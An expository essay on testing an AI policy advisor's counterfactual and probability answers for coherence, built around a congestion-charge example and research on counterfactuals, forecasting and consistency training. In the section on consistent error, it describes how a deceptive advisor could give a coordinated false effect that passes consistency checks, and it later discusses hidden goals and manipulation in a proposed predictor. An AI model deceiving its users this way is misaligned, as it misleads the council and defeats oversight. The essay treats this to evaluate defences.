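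Percentage changes don't mirror each other in this way. The same charge raises the share of cities meeting the target by 75% (from 40 to 70) and cuts the share missing it by 50% (from 60 to 30). Choosing to report one share or the other can even change where the charge seems to work best. Suppose it raises the share meeting the target from 80% to 90% among cities with fairly clean air, and from 10% to 20% among dirtier ones. The share meeting the target doubles among the dirtier cities and rises by only an eighth among the cleaner ones. But the share missing it falls by half among the cleaner cities and by only a ninth among the dirtier ones. An advisor could correctly say both that the charge increases success most in dirtier cities and that it reduces failure most in cleaner ones.

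Asking an advisor only how much a charge changes the probability of meeting a target can hide an error, which the tester can avoid by asking for the probabilities with and without the charge. Suppose the advisor puts the probability of meeting the target at 0.70 with the charge and 0.40 without it. In other sessions, it puts the probability of missing the target at 0.40 with the charge and 0.70 without it. The effect is 30 points each time, but the probabilities of meeting and missing the target add up to 1.1 in both cases. A stray number in the prompt, like those in Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, could cause this error.

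To find out whether framing changes the advisor's prediction, a tester needs several wordings within each frame. Suppose four wordings about meeting the target with the charge get 0.68, 0.70, 0.72 and 0.74. Four wordings about missing it get 0.40, 0.38, 0.36 and 0.34, which imply chances of meeting it of 0.60, 0.62, 0.64 and 0.66. A tester who had asked only the questions that produced 0.68 and 0.66 would have learned little, because that gap of 0.02 is smaller than the variation within each frame. All eight answers together show a clearer pattern, with every answer from the first frame higher than every answer from the second. If the frame made no difference, all 70 ways to divide the eight answers into two groups of four would be equally likely, and only two of them would separate the groups completely, a chance of about 3%. The averages, 0.71 and 0.63, suggest that the frame moved the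 prediction by about 8 percentage points. One result could still be luck, so the tester should repeat the comparison with other policies.

### Conditions that are logically equivalent

Suppose the city has a congestion charge and a bus subsidy, and the council may drop either or both to save money. "The council drops the charge or the subsidy" and "the council does not keep both" are logically equivalent if "or" includes dropping both.

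Two conditional forecasts must match if their conditions are equivalent. Suppose the advisor gives the city a 0.68 chance of meeting its target if the council drops the charge or the subsidy, but a 0.50 chance if the council doesn't keep both. A bettor can sell a bet on the target at 0.68 under the first condition and buy the same bet at 0.50 under the second. The bettor gains 0.18 if the council drops at least one measure, and both bets are refunded otherwise. If the advisor also gives a 0.5 chance that the council will drop something, the bettor can pay 0.09 for a side bet that returns 0.18 if the council keeps both measures. The bettor then makes a profit of 0.09 whatever happens.

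The same two numbers may be acceptable as answers to a counterfactual question. Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion (2018), in *Two switches in the theory of counterfactuals*, asked people to imagine a hallway with a light in the middle and a switch at each end. The light is on when both switches are up or both are down, and off otherwise. At the moment both are up, so the light is on. Each participant read one sentence about what would happen if the switches were different, and judged it true, false or indeterminate. They also judged a control sentence with an obvious answer. The study recruited 2,299 native speakers of American English online and rejected 38% of the responses, mostly because people got the control sentence wrong. The remaining 1,425 responses were as follows:

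| Condition | The light would be | True | False | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch A was down | Off | 66.0% | 2.3% | 31.6% |
| Switch B was down | Off | 65.1% | 3.0% | 31.9% |
| Switch A or switch B was down | Off | 69.3% | 3.9% | 26.8% |
| The switches were not both up | Off | 22.0% | 36.6% | 41.4% |
| The switches were not both up | On | 21.5% | 31.5% | 47.0% |

The third and fourth conditions are equivalent, but the share of "true" answers fell by 47 percentage points. Ciardelli and colleagues checked several less interesting explanations for the drop. At most 19% of people took "or" to mean that only one switch was down, because in a separate test with both switches down, 81% still judged "switch A or switch B is down" to be true. If people had misread "not both up" as "both down", most should have accepted the last sentence in the table, but few did. The phrase was not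 too hard to understand, either. When the researchers changed the wiring so that the light was on only with both switches up, 85% accepted that it would be off if the switches were not both up.

The most likely explanation is that the two phrases make people imagine different things. "A or B was down" names two possibilities, and people considered each one with the other switch left where it was. "Not both up" made people think about the positions of both switches, so they also considered the case with both down, in which the light stays on.

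This is a problem for Stalnaker and Lewis, who judge a counterfactual by the possible worlds most like ours. However likeness is measured, each of the closest worlds where the switches are not both up must also be among the closest where A is down or the closest where B is down. Most people said the light would be off in each of those cases, so on this view they should also have accepted the fourth sentence. Ciardelli and colleagues propose that people hold some facts fixed as background and let the facts at issue vary freely. Lassiter, in *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals*, agrees that the experiment exposes a problem but argues that the new account makes several wrong predictions.

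In a related experiment, reported in *Against Similarity*, McHugh and Klockowicz tested a rule that both Stalnaker and Lewis accept: if A would lead to B, B would lead to A, and A would lead to C, then B would lead to C. People who accepted all three premises rejected the conclusion in 28% of cases on average. A tester therefore shouldn't assume that "if the council had adopted the charge" and "if the council had bought the toll cameras" are interchangeable just because each would have led to the other.

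### Fine's case against substitution

The philosopher Kit Fine argued in 2012 that logic itself gives reason to stop treating equivalent conditions as interchangeable. He showed that free substitution conflicts with other rules that seem just as secure, for example that if A would lead to C, and B would lead to C, then "A or B" would lead to C. *Counterfactuals without Possible Worlds?*, a critical discussion of Fine's theory, has an example about a patient called Sue that shows what is at stake:

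1. If Sue took her pills, she would get better.
2. Taking her pills is logically equivalent to taking them with cyanide or taking them without it.
3. By substitution, if Sue took her pills with cyanide or took them without it, she would get better.
4. A condition with "or" in it seems to cover each option, so if Sue took her pills with cyanide, she would get better.

The first statement may be true and the last is false, so one of the steps between them must be invalid. Fine rejects the substitution step. In his theory, a counterfactual is true only if the outcome would follow from every way of making its condition true. Mentioning the cyanide adds a way that the phrase "took her pills" did not include.

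A defender of Stalnaker or Lewis can instead reject the fourth step and say that only the closest possibilities matter. But if Sue is much more likely to take the pills than the cyanide, the closest possibilities are ones in which she takes the pills. On this view, "if Sue took her pills or the cyanide, she would get better" is then true, though most people would call it false.

Fine's alternative has a similar difficulty. "If it had snowed yesterday, I would have gone skiing" can be true even though 100 feet of snow would have stopped anyone from skiing. But Fine's theory makes the claim false, because 100 feet of snow is one way for it to have snowed. *Counterfactuals without Possible Worlds?* considers adding a measure of closeness to exclude such freak cases, but finds that Fine would then have to give up one of the rules he wanted to save.

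Neither side has a theory that fits every example, so a tester shouldn't count a changed answer as an error just because two conditions are logically equivalent. Suppose the city would have a 0.70 chance of meeting its target if it dropped only the charge, 0.66 if it dropped only the bus subsidy and 0.20 if it dropped both. An advisor asked about dropping "the charge or the subsidy" may reasonably consider dropping one at a time and say about 0.68. When asked what would happen if the council "did not keep both", it may also consider dropping both and say 0.50. The tester can avoid the disagreement by asking about each of the three cases separately. Those questions leave much less room for interpretation, so a changed answer to any of them is much stronger evidence of a mistake.

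### Splitting one outcome into several

Spelling out the possibilities can also change judgments about outcomes. As with ranges of stock returns, the parts must add up to the whole.

People break this rule when they imagine how history could have gone. Tetlock (2015), in *Counterfactual History*, describes experiments on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which ended peacefully. The experimenters asked when a peaceful ending became inevitable and when a violent ending became impossible. The probabilities people give for the two endings should add up to one, and they roughly do. But if the experimenters first ask people to think about particular ways the crisis could have turned violent, such as a collision between a Soviet submarine and an American destroyer, the probabilities add up to far more than one.

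Expertise doesn't prevent this. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) found that the more effort professional observers of world politics put into exploring alternative histories, the more they risked giving too much probability to too many scenarios.

If the probabilities sum to more than one, the answers conflict, but the judgment made before anyone listed the alternatives may still have been wrong. Tetlock and Lebow also found that experts with strong theories and a preference for neat explanations were more likely to dismiss suggestions that history had nearly gone another way. These experts may have given the alternatives too little probability at the start. In another study that Tetlock describes, thinking about other possible outcomes helped forecasters remember their original predictions, which reduced hindsight bias. Tetlock and Lebow conclude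 that good judgment means balancing the two ways of posing a historical question.

A council faces the same problem when a report lists everything that might go wrong with a charge. Suppose an advisor gives a 0.30 chance that the city would miss its target with the charge and 0.60 without it. In separate sessions, the tester asks for the chance of each range above the target of 10 micrograms:

| Fine particles with the charge | Probability |
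|---|---|
| Above 10 and up to 11 micrograms | 0.20 |
| Above 11 and up to 12 micrograms | 0.12 |
| Above 12 micrograms | 0.08 |
| Total | 0.40 |

The ranges cover every way of missing the target and can't overlap, so their probabilities should have added up to 0.30. The mistake also changes the estimated effect if the tester splits up only one side of the comparison. In the first two answers, the charge reduces the chance of missing the target by 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30, but with the list's total of 0.40 in place of 0.30, the effect is only 0.20. A tester who splits the outcome with the charge should therefore split it the same way without the charge. The advisor could still be incoherent, because if the split also raised the probability without the charge by 0.10, the effect would return to 0.30 and hide both errors. The tester therefore still needs to check each total.

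A list of causes needs more care than a list of ranges. An advisor might give a 0.15 chance that the city would miss its target because of wildfire smoke, 0.15 because traffic moved to the ring road, and 0.10 because a court suspended the charge. These also add up to 0.40, but smoke and displaced traffic could both contribute in the same year, and adding them would count that year twice. The advisor could therefore give 0.30 for missing the target overall and still be consistent.

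### One name for several policies

Splitting a policy into versions is different from splitting an outcome, because the versions may have different effects. "Cut traffic by a fifth" describes a result that a council could achieve by charging drivers or by closing roads. A charge may let the remaining cars move more freely, while closing roads may leave them in queues or send them past a monitor on a street that used to be quiet.

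In a standard example from the philosophy of science, Spirtes and Scheines (*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*) imagine researchers who think that high total cholesterol causes heart disease and don't know that it has two components. In their example, LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL prevents it. A person with high LDL and low HDL has "medium" total cholesterol, and so does a person with low LDL and high HDL, but the chance of heart disease is 0.8 for the first person and 0.1 for the second. Spirtes and Scheines call an intervention on total cholesterol ambiguous because setting the total doesn't determine the levels of LDL and HDL.

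In the example, the chance of heart disease across the whole population is about 0.48, so bringing everyone to a medium level could sharply cut or raise the rate, depending on the version. Among people who already have a medium level, the rate is about 0.61, which neither version would produce.

A randomised trial would not reveal the problem. If the trial used a drug that raised HDL and lowered LDL, the result would be 0.1, and nothing in the data would show that another drug could reach the same total and produce 0.8. Spirtes and Scheines accept several answers about what a medium level would do. An advisor could give both figures, say that it can't tell, or average them using probabilities for the two versions. Spirtes and Scheines call it misleading to report just one figure without saying that others are possible.

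The ambiguity matters for some outcomes but not others. In a second set of figures from Spirtes and Scheines, both ways of reaching a medium level produce a 0.3 chance of heart disease. The question about heart disease then has one right answer, although the two versions still have different effects on another disease that depends only on HDL. A charge and a road closure that remove the same number of cars might have the same effect on road deaths but different effects on air quality.

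An advisor can therefore give different answers about a charge and a closure without being inconsistent, but those answers limit what it can say about cutting traffic in general. Suppose it says that cutting traffic by a fifth would lower fine particles by 0.6 micrograms if the council used a charge and by 0.2 if it closed roads. If those are the only two methods, the advisor's answer for the same cut with no method specified should lie between 0.2 and 0.6. An answer of 0.7 would be an error whichever method the advisor had in mind. An answer of 0.5 is possible if the advisor thinks there is a 0.75 probability that the council would use a charge, since 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5. The tester can ask about that probability in a separate session.

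### How much of the policy to specify

Epidemiologists have argued for years over whether a causal question has an answer if it doesn't specify the method of intervention. In 2008 Hernán and Taubman criticised studies of obesity's effect on mortality for not specifying how people would lose weight. Two methods could give the same person the same body mass index but different chances of dying. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* adds that even "had there been no obesity" is ambiguous, because losing weight from the waist probably has different consequences from losing it from the hips.

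Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replies that the effect of obesity does not depend on how anyone changes it. He defines the effect by imagining that nature sets a person's obesity to a certain level and leaves everything else intact, including the way the body responds. Knowing such an effect can be useful even if nobody can change its cause directly. Governments can restrict cigarette advertising more easily than smoking, but knowing what smoking does still helps researchers predict the results of many policies. Similarly, an estimate of how traffic affects a city's air could help a council compare charges, closures and cheaper buses.

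Others object that Hernán's approach excludes too much. In *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016) point out that heat waves cause deaths although nobody can feasibly stop a heat wave, and that researchers regarded high cholesterol as a cause of heart disease long before statins could lower it effectively. Likewise, an advisor can be right that traffic pollutes the air without having a particular policy in mind.

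This dispute matters less for a council than it may seem, because a council has to choose how to reduce traffic. Pearl agrees that a partly specified action, such as painting a wall "red or blue", has a range of effects unless further assumptions narrow the range to one. He also treats the effect of obesity and the effect of a particular diet as different quantities. So on either view, an advisor can give one answer for "less traffic" and another for "less traffic because of a £10 charge". It makes an error only if it gives the first answer when asked about the charge.

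The question also has to name the alternative. An advisor could correctly say that the charge would raise the chance of meeting the target by 30 percentage points compared with doing nothing and by 15 compared with cheaper buses. It contradicts itself only if it gives both figures for the same alternative.

However, no description can settle every detail. In *Authors' Reply to*, a letter about their article, Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) complain that advocates of well-defined interventions have never explained what makes an intervention well defined. Even a charge with a fixed price, hours, boundary and start date leaves open how the council enforces it, which vehicles it exempts and what it does with the money.

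Spirtes and Scheines's second example suggests that a description is specific enough when the remaining versions of the policy would all have the same effect on the outcome in question. The tester can ask the advisor about the details still open. If it predicts the same air quality whether cameras or toll booths collect the charge, the council can leave that choice out of the question. If exempting diesel lorries would lower the chance of meeting the target from 0.70 to 0.55, the question has to say whether they are exempt. A description that omits the collection method might still be too vague for a question about cost, because toll booths and cameras could differ widely in price.

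## What passing the checks shows about accuracy

Careful wording prevents false alarms, but it can't catch an advisor that is wrong without contradicting itself. Suppose an advisor believes that no policy ever has an effect. Told that cities with congestion charges have cleaner air, it credits the national grants that paid for their electric buses. It gives a city a 0.7 chance of meeting its air-quality target with the grant and 0.2 without it, and says that a charge changes neither figure. As in the earlier example, the grant has a 0.5 chance, or 0.8 if the council adopts the charge and 0.2 if it doesn't. The advisor then answers as follows:

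| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Will the council adopt the charge? | 0.50 |
| If the council adopts it, will the city meet the target? | 0.60 |
| If the council rejects it, will the city meet the target? | 0.30 |
| If the council rejects it, would the city have met the target with the charge? | 0.30 |
| If a lottery imposes the charge, will the city meet the target? | 0.45 |
| If a lottery rules the charge out, will the city meet the target? | 0.45 |
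| Does the charge make the difference? | 0 |

These answers pass every check. The three-part identity requires 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.45 for an imposed charge, and the back-door formula requires 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45. In terms of response types, 45% of cities meet the target with or without the charge, and 55% never do. The advisor says "no effect" however the question is worded. The answers would also pass a more sophisticated consistency check, because a single probability distribution produces them all.

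An accurate advisor could give the same answers to all nine questions in the earlier test of conditional and interventional answers, because the two advisors disagree only about what happens without the charge. The nine questions cover the grant, the council's decision and the city's chances with the charge.

### Evidence that could expose the error

Randomly assigning the charge to cities would reveal the advisor's error. Suppose a government imposes the charge on 100 randomly chosen cities and rules it out in another 100, and that 70 of the first group and 40 of the second meet the target. If charges had no effect, the groups would typically differ by about 7 percentage points by chance, so a gap of 30 points would be very unlikely. With only ten cities in each group, the typical chance difference would be about 22 points, so seven cities meeting the target in one group and four in the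 other would be weak evidence that the charge works.

A coherent advisor could keep its view even after the large lottery. The results are about 10,000 times more likely if charges raise the success rate from 40% to 70% than if every city had a 55% chance. An advisor that had given the first possibility a 1% chance and the second 99% should now give the first about 99%. But an advisor that had assigned a probability of exactly 0 to charges having any effect would stay at 0 and attribute the gap to luck. A tester can find this out in advance by asking the advisor what it would conclude from such a result.

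The tester can also ask why the charge would do nothing. The advisor has to say that drivers would ignore the charge, that less traffic would not clean the air, or that something else would cancel the benefit. People can count cars and measure exhaust, so the tester can investigate each explanation.

### Contradictions that break no law

Agents that contradict themselves less tend to be more accurate on forecasts that resolve, as the earlier correlations showed. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* extends this finding to answers that are coherent but odd. Suppose an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These numbers are coherent, because Austria is one of those countries and has the lower probability. But they imply that if Russia invades any of these countries, there is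 an 87.5% chance (7/8) that it will invade Austria. FutureSearch would raise the 8% a little and lower the 7% a lot.

A council's advisor could make the same kind of mistake. If it gave an 8% chance that the charge would lower fine-particle levels at all and a 7% chance that it would halve them, it would be implying that the charge, if it worked at all, would have about an 88% chance of halving them.

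FutureSearch gave nine forecasting agents the same 1,430 yes-or-no questions about recent events and let them search a frozen copy of the web from before the outcomes. A reviewing model then looked for forecasts that didn't fit together and changed them, using only questions the agent could have seen. FutureSearch measured inconsistency by how far the reviewer moved the forecasts, which averaged 0.96 percentage points per question for the most consistent agent, built on Claude Opus 5, and 2.04 for the least consistent, built on Claude Sonnet 5. These were also the most and least accurate agents, and the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy across all nine was 0.85. FutureSearch could distinguish 26 of the 36 pairs of agents by inconsistency, compared with 22 by accuracy scores.

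With only nine agents, a correlation of 0.85 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.97 even if the agents were independent, and several of them share a model. Opus 5's training data also ended close to the dates of the questions, although FutureSearch looked for leaked answers and found none.

A bigger problem is that the reviewer needs knowledge of the world, because probability theory alone can't show that an invasion of Austria is unlikely. If the reviewer is a good forecaster, the distance it moves an agent's forecasts partly measures how far they were from good forecasts, whether or not they conflicted with each other. The effect of the repairs also fits this explanation, since accuracy improved for all nine agents, significantly for four, and tended to improve most where the reviewer had moved the forecasts furthest. Comparing these results with those of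 a reviewer that sees only one question at a time would help to separate the effect of consistency from that of the reviewer's knowledge.

FutureSearch, which sells forecasting, recommends the measure for questions too distant to grade, including those 30 years away. But every question in the study resolved within weeks or months, and claims about effects never resolve. The no-effect advisor gives the right chance of success for a city whose council adopts the charge, so checking its forecasts against outcomes in such cities would make it look reliable.

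### Does consistent error take effort?

FutureSearch argues that being consistent but wrong "takes effort", because each forecast must be defensible and the errors must all be coordinated. This argument is good for unrelated mistakes. Suppose an advisor correctly gives adoption a 0.5 chance, but its other three answers in the three-part identity are each 10 percentage points too high or too low at random. The errors cancel only if all three go in the same direction, which happens a quarter of the time. For ten unrelated policies, the advisor would pass all ten checks about once in a million tries.

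A false belief about causes can make an advisor's errors consistent with each other without any planning. The no-effect advisor's answers fit together because it calculates all of them from one mistaken assumption. The same is true of an advisor that systematically treats charges as harmful, or one that has learned from a literature with a shared bias.

Deliberate deception may not take much more effort. An advisor that wanted to stop the charge could choose a false effect and calculate everything else correctly. Separate copies of it wouldn't need to communicate if each applied the same rule. It would be harder to make the story fit what people can check, such as traffic counts and results from other cities. FutureSearch's argument is therefore stronger when there are more known facts to check an advisor's claims against. It is weakest for new policies, about which a council has few facts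 and most needs advice.

### Scoring counterfactuals in simulations

Counterfactual claims about a simulation can be checked, because an organiser can return the simulation to an earlier point, change one action and see what happens. The US intelligence research agency IARPA used this approach in a programme described in *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*. Intelligence analysts often review a failure and conclude that another method would have prevented it, but there had been little research on how often such conclusions are right. In FOCUS, hundreds of people predicted outcomes in complex simulations.

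IARPA says the programme helped analysts answer questions about how history would have been different, but its summary gives no accuracy figures and doesn't mention coherence checks. The summary therefore doesn't show whether people whose related answers are consistent also make better counterfactual forecasts, though the programme's design could test this.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI models, using Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities and compete. A model reads a report on turn 60 and predicts the state of the game up to 210 turns later. For an interventional question, the researchers copy the saved game, change a civilisation's government to a republic or add 500 gold to its treasury, and let the game run. The model's estimate of P(y | do(x)) can then be scored against the outcome, because nothing in the game's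 history led to the change.

In a pilot with nine models, telling each model about the change brought its forecasts closer, on average, to what happened in the altered game. This held for both changes, with improvements between 0.013 and 0.062. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 for an ordinary forecast, 0.165 when the researchers added an empty condition, and 0.360 when the condition was the change to a republic. This suggests the model responded to the content of the condition and not just to the word "if". It doesn't show that the model responded correctly, since answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

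The no-effect advisor would do badly in such a test whenever the change mattered. But Lee and colleagues describe their interventions as demonstrations, and leave checks on the coherence of conditional answers to future work. A tester could use the same game to ask for all the answers in the three-part identity, calculate the residual and compare it with the advisor's error in the altered game. Running each version many times would also give observed frequencies to compare with the advisor's probabilities. Even if the residual and the error were strongly correlated in the game, they might not be for real policies. Lee and colleagues warn that the game is simplified and that its computer players follow fixed rules, while drivers and voters adapt.

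A simulator can also score claims about a single case. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a model trained only on what happened can't work out, without further assumptions, what a different action would have done under the same hidden disturbance. More data or a larger model doesn't remove this limit. The paper's proposed solution takes the observed outcome and adds the difference between the model's predictions for the two actions.

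For example, suppose a city without a charge measures 10.3 micrograms of fine particles. The advisor would have predicted 10.0 without the charge and 9.2 with it. Its estimate for the same year with the charge is 10.3 + (9.2 − 10.0) = 9.5, which carries over the extra 0.3 that dry weather may have caused. This method works if the weather and the charge affect the air separately, but it can fail if dry weather also changes how much pollution the charge prevents.

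On four simulators, the estimates explained 38–46% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes before the correction and 86–96% after it. The corrected estimates were accurate because of an assumption about how actions and disturbances combine, but an advisor could apply a false assumption just as consistently.

### Policies whose effects researchers have measured

Published evaluations provide evidence about real policies. The 40 cases in the paper by He come from studies that used randomised trials or other methods to separate an effect from confounding. In 14 cases the models answered yes or no, for example when asked whether a minimum wage increase had reduced employment. In the other 26 they chose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change. GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each answered every question ten times under each of five prompts,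 for a total of 8,000 answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

He also classified each finding by whether an informed layperson would expect it. Across all the prompts, accuracy on the three-way questions was 68.2% for obvious findings, 72.9% for ambiguous ones and 69% for surprising ones. Surprising findings were therefore no harder on average, but asking a model to think step by step raised accuracy on them by only 13.8 percentage points, compared with 26.7 on obvious findings.

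| Prompt | Accuracy on all three-way questions | Accuracy on surprising ones |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| "Experienced econometrician" | 53.3% | 64.7% |
| Think step by step | 93.1% | 83.8% |
| List causes and confounders first | 94.0% | 85.0% |
| Invented consensus that the policy had no effect | 34.2% | 41.6% |

He calls intuitiveness the dominant factor, citing large differences in difficulty between cases. But the statistical model already accounts for the three categories, so the categories don't explain those differences. Three people who checked the classification also agreed only moderately.

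The no-effect advisor would score better on this test than it should. For 13 of the 21 surprising findings, the question is yes-or-no and the right answer is no. By always denying an effect, the advisor would get those 13 (62%) right and miss the other eight, where the policy caused an increase or a decrease. An invented consensus that nothing had happened also helped the models on some questions by accident.

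In many of their errors, the real models predicted an effect in the wrong direction. When a policy had caused an increase, 72% of the wrong answers to three-way questions predicted a decrease. In one well-known study, lateness increased after daycare centres introduced fines for parents who collected their children late. The models got this right only 39% of the time. Such errors recurred when He repeated the questions, which is why majority votes helped so little.

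This is direct evidence that an answer can be repeatable and wrong. But He asked for categories instead of probabilities and didn't check whether related answers fitted together, so the study didn't test coherence. A tester could add questions about each policy's confounders, conditional forecasts and effects, then see whether the models with the smallest residuals also predicted the published findings best.

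That comparison would be harder to interpret if the models remembered the studies' results. He chose prominent studies published between 1990 and 2020 that the models had probably encountered in training. A study's citation count did not predict accuracy, which He takes as evidence that the models weren't just recalling results. But with only 40 studies, all of them prominent, the citation test could easily miss an effect of familiarity.

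### Agreement between forecasters as a substitute for truth

When no simulation or published study exists, organisers can reward forecasters for predicting each other's answers. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide people with strong forecasting records into separate teams and pay each person by how close their answer is to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to try to find the truth, the best strategy is to do the same.

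Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing can win with any shared answer, even a careless one. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three forecasters get a prize if they all give the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could win by researching the question carefully and all saying 500 million, or by skipping the research and all saying 0. If they all know that one of them always does the research, and they expect careful research to lead to the same answer, the others can no longer expect to win by saying 0.

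Karger and colleagues tested the incentive on ten questions whose answers would later be known, on topics such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The first could win prizes for accuracy, the second for matching a panel of proven forecasters, and the third through a random draw. On the main measure, where lower is better, their median scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively. Rewarding people for matching the panel therefore worked about as well as rewarding accuracy, though it did slightly worse on a second measure that used the whole range of each forecast.

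But the panel in this experiment was itself competing for accuracy prizes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the set-up is closer to proxy scoring, in which people try to match a reliable stand-in for the truth, than to teams predicting each other. The experiment shows that a good stand-in can motivate people, but not that two teams with no access to the truth will produce one.

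In the second study, the true answers were not available. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, both overall and under each of 11 policies and two combinations of them. The forecasters had to imagine the government imposing each policy immediately with everything else unchanged, so that they would not treat a mask mandate, for example, as a sign of a worse epidemic.

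The teams ranked the policies similarly by lives saved in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths, more than 40,000. Later research supported some of the ranking, including the low position of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave less support to the teams' choice of the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, although governments used the term for measures of very different strictness.

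The forecast of total deaths in 2020 was the only part of the exercise that could be checked against the outcome, and it shows the danger of relying on agreement. The forecasters' median estimate was 280,000, and the actual number was almost 379,000. The teams hadn't communicated, but they could read the same epidemiological models and news reports. An error in the total can also carry over to the estimated effect of a policy. The forecasters expected a mask mandate to prevent about 30,000 deaths, or 11% of their forecast total. If the 11% was right, the mandate would have prevented about 41,000 of the deaths that actually occurred.

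Reciprocal scoring rewards agreement between forecasters, whereas a consistency check tests whether one forecaster's own answers agree. Karger and colleagues didn't measure whether the more coherent forecasters were better at estimating policy effects. A council could use reciprocal scoring with advisors from several developers, but models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes. Advisors that always predicted no effect would agree perfectly and get the highest score, even when the policies did have effects.

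### Training an advisor to remove its contradictions

If contradictions often accompany errors, training an advisor to avoid contradictions might make it more accurate. The most ambitious version of this idea is the Scientist AI described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes training a predictor by removing inconsistencies among its probabilities and between those probabilities and a fixed set of data. The aim is for the predictor to match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from some starting beliefs and the data.

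The design separates what people say from what is true. If a consultant's report claims that charges have no effect on air quality, the training data record only that the consultant made the claim. The statement that charges have no effect is separate and hidden, and has its own probability. A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that could account for the data and must include this one, and the predictor then judges each of them. This is meant to prevent a problem Dragonevskiy described, in which a model's answer depends on what kind of author the question seems to come from.

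Training also never rewards the predictor for what happens after people act on its answers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents this as central to the safety case, because such rewards could teach a system to manipulate people. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own advice, because Bengio and colleagues treat giving an answer as an intervention. For example, it can estimate what the council would do after hearing a particular forecast.

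Their argument against deception resembles FutureSearch's claim about effort. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to understate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They prove a bound on the chance that training produces such a predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised predictors with similar training errors, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 1,000.

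The bound is useful only if R and C are both small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because many answers would have to be wrong together, and that C is small because training doesn't reward harmful consequences. But if one internal feature can shift many answers at once, coordinated errors might be more common than the number of answers suggests. Bengio and colleagues accept that the network could contain beliefs it can't express in words. They also don't rule out a hidden goal-seeking process, but argue that it would have to appear in the stated explanations or produce the coordinated errors they expect to be rare.

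None of this rules out an advisor that wrongly says charges have no effect. Bengio and colleagues use "honest" to mean calibrated and free of strategy, which allows for mistakes caused by poor data or bad starting beliefs. If the data contain no lotteries and the starting beliefs strongly favour grants as the explanation for clean air, an honest predictor could conclude that charges do nothing. Their safety argument does not cover harm from uncoordinated honest mistakes. The system is also still a design. Bengio and colleagues specify what converting text into statements must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it, and LawZero proposes experiments to test their assumptions.

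Dragonevskiy's no-arbitrage training has been tried on small models. The main experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and compared training on facts alone with training that also penalised the model for any profit a bettor could make from its answers. A later version added a calibration score on statements known to be true or false.

| Training | Typical sure profit from a statement and its negation | Accuracy on new facts | Accuracy on chains of comparisons |
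|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 55% | 72% |
| Facts only | 0.331 | 86% | 95% |
| Facts and betting penalty | 0.003 | 79% | 70% |
| Facts, betting penalty and calibration | 0.0015 | 85% | 91% |

Training on facts alone made the model much more accurate but also more contradictory. With the betting penalty, accuracy fell because of the runs that collapsed. Some of those models gave everything a probability of about 0.5, while others gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but no longer matched the facts. The penalty is zero in both cases, so it does not push the model out of either state.

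The calibration score restored the accuracy by supplying known facts. Dragonevskiy notes that no logical bet can exploit someone whose beliefs are coherent, even if they believe the earth is flat, and that knowledge comes only from the supplied facts. A trainer can look up river lengths and capital cities, but to supply facts about the effects of policies, the trainer would need results from trials, evaluations or simulations, which a council usually lacks.

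### Removing a contradiction by spoiling a right answer

Consistency training can also make individual answers worse. Take the advisor from the earlier test that gave 0.60 for both an adopted and an imposed charge, and 0.30 for a charge that the council had rejected. Of these answers, only the one about the imposed charge was wrong. If the chance of adoption stays at 0.5, all of the following changes satisfy the three-part identity:

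| Change | If adopted | If imposed | If rejected, with the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the answer about the lottery | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Change the answer about rejection | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Make the smallest overall change | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The trainer can't tell from the identity which row to prefer. In the second row, the advisor has removed the contradiction by no longer treating rejection as evidence of having no grant. In the third, which minimises the sum of squared changes, the wrong answer becomes more accurate, but two right answers become less accurate. The total squared error still falls from 0.0225 to 0.0075, but a council that asked only about adoption would get worse advice.

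Questions about the grant would help, because the second row conflicts with the chances of success with and without the grant. The advisor could remove that conflict too by changing its beliefs about grants. Each further question makes a convenient repair harder, but an advisor can answer all of them consistently and still be wrong, as the no-effect advisor does. Its penalty is zero from the start, so consistency training would not change it.

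### What to hold back from training

A tester who reuses the trainer's questions may learn only that the advisor has memorised a pattern. Dragonevskiy trained another small model with the phrase "it is not the case that" and then tested it with "it is false that". The typical sure profit was 0.0052 with the new phrase, compared with less than 0.00001 with the old one and 0.126 for a model trained without the penalty. Most of the improvement therefore carried over to the new phrase, but some depended on the original one.

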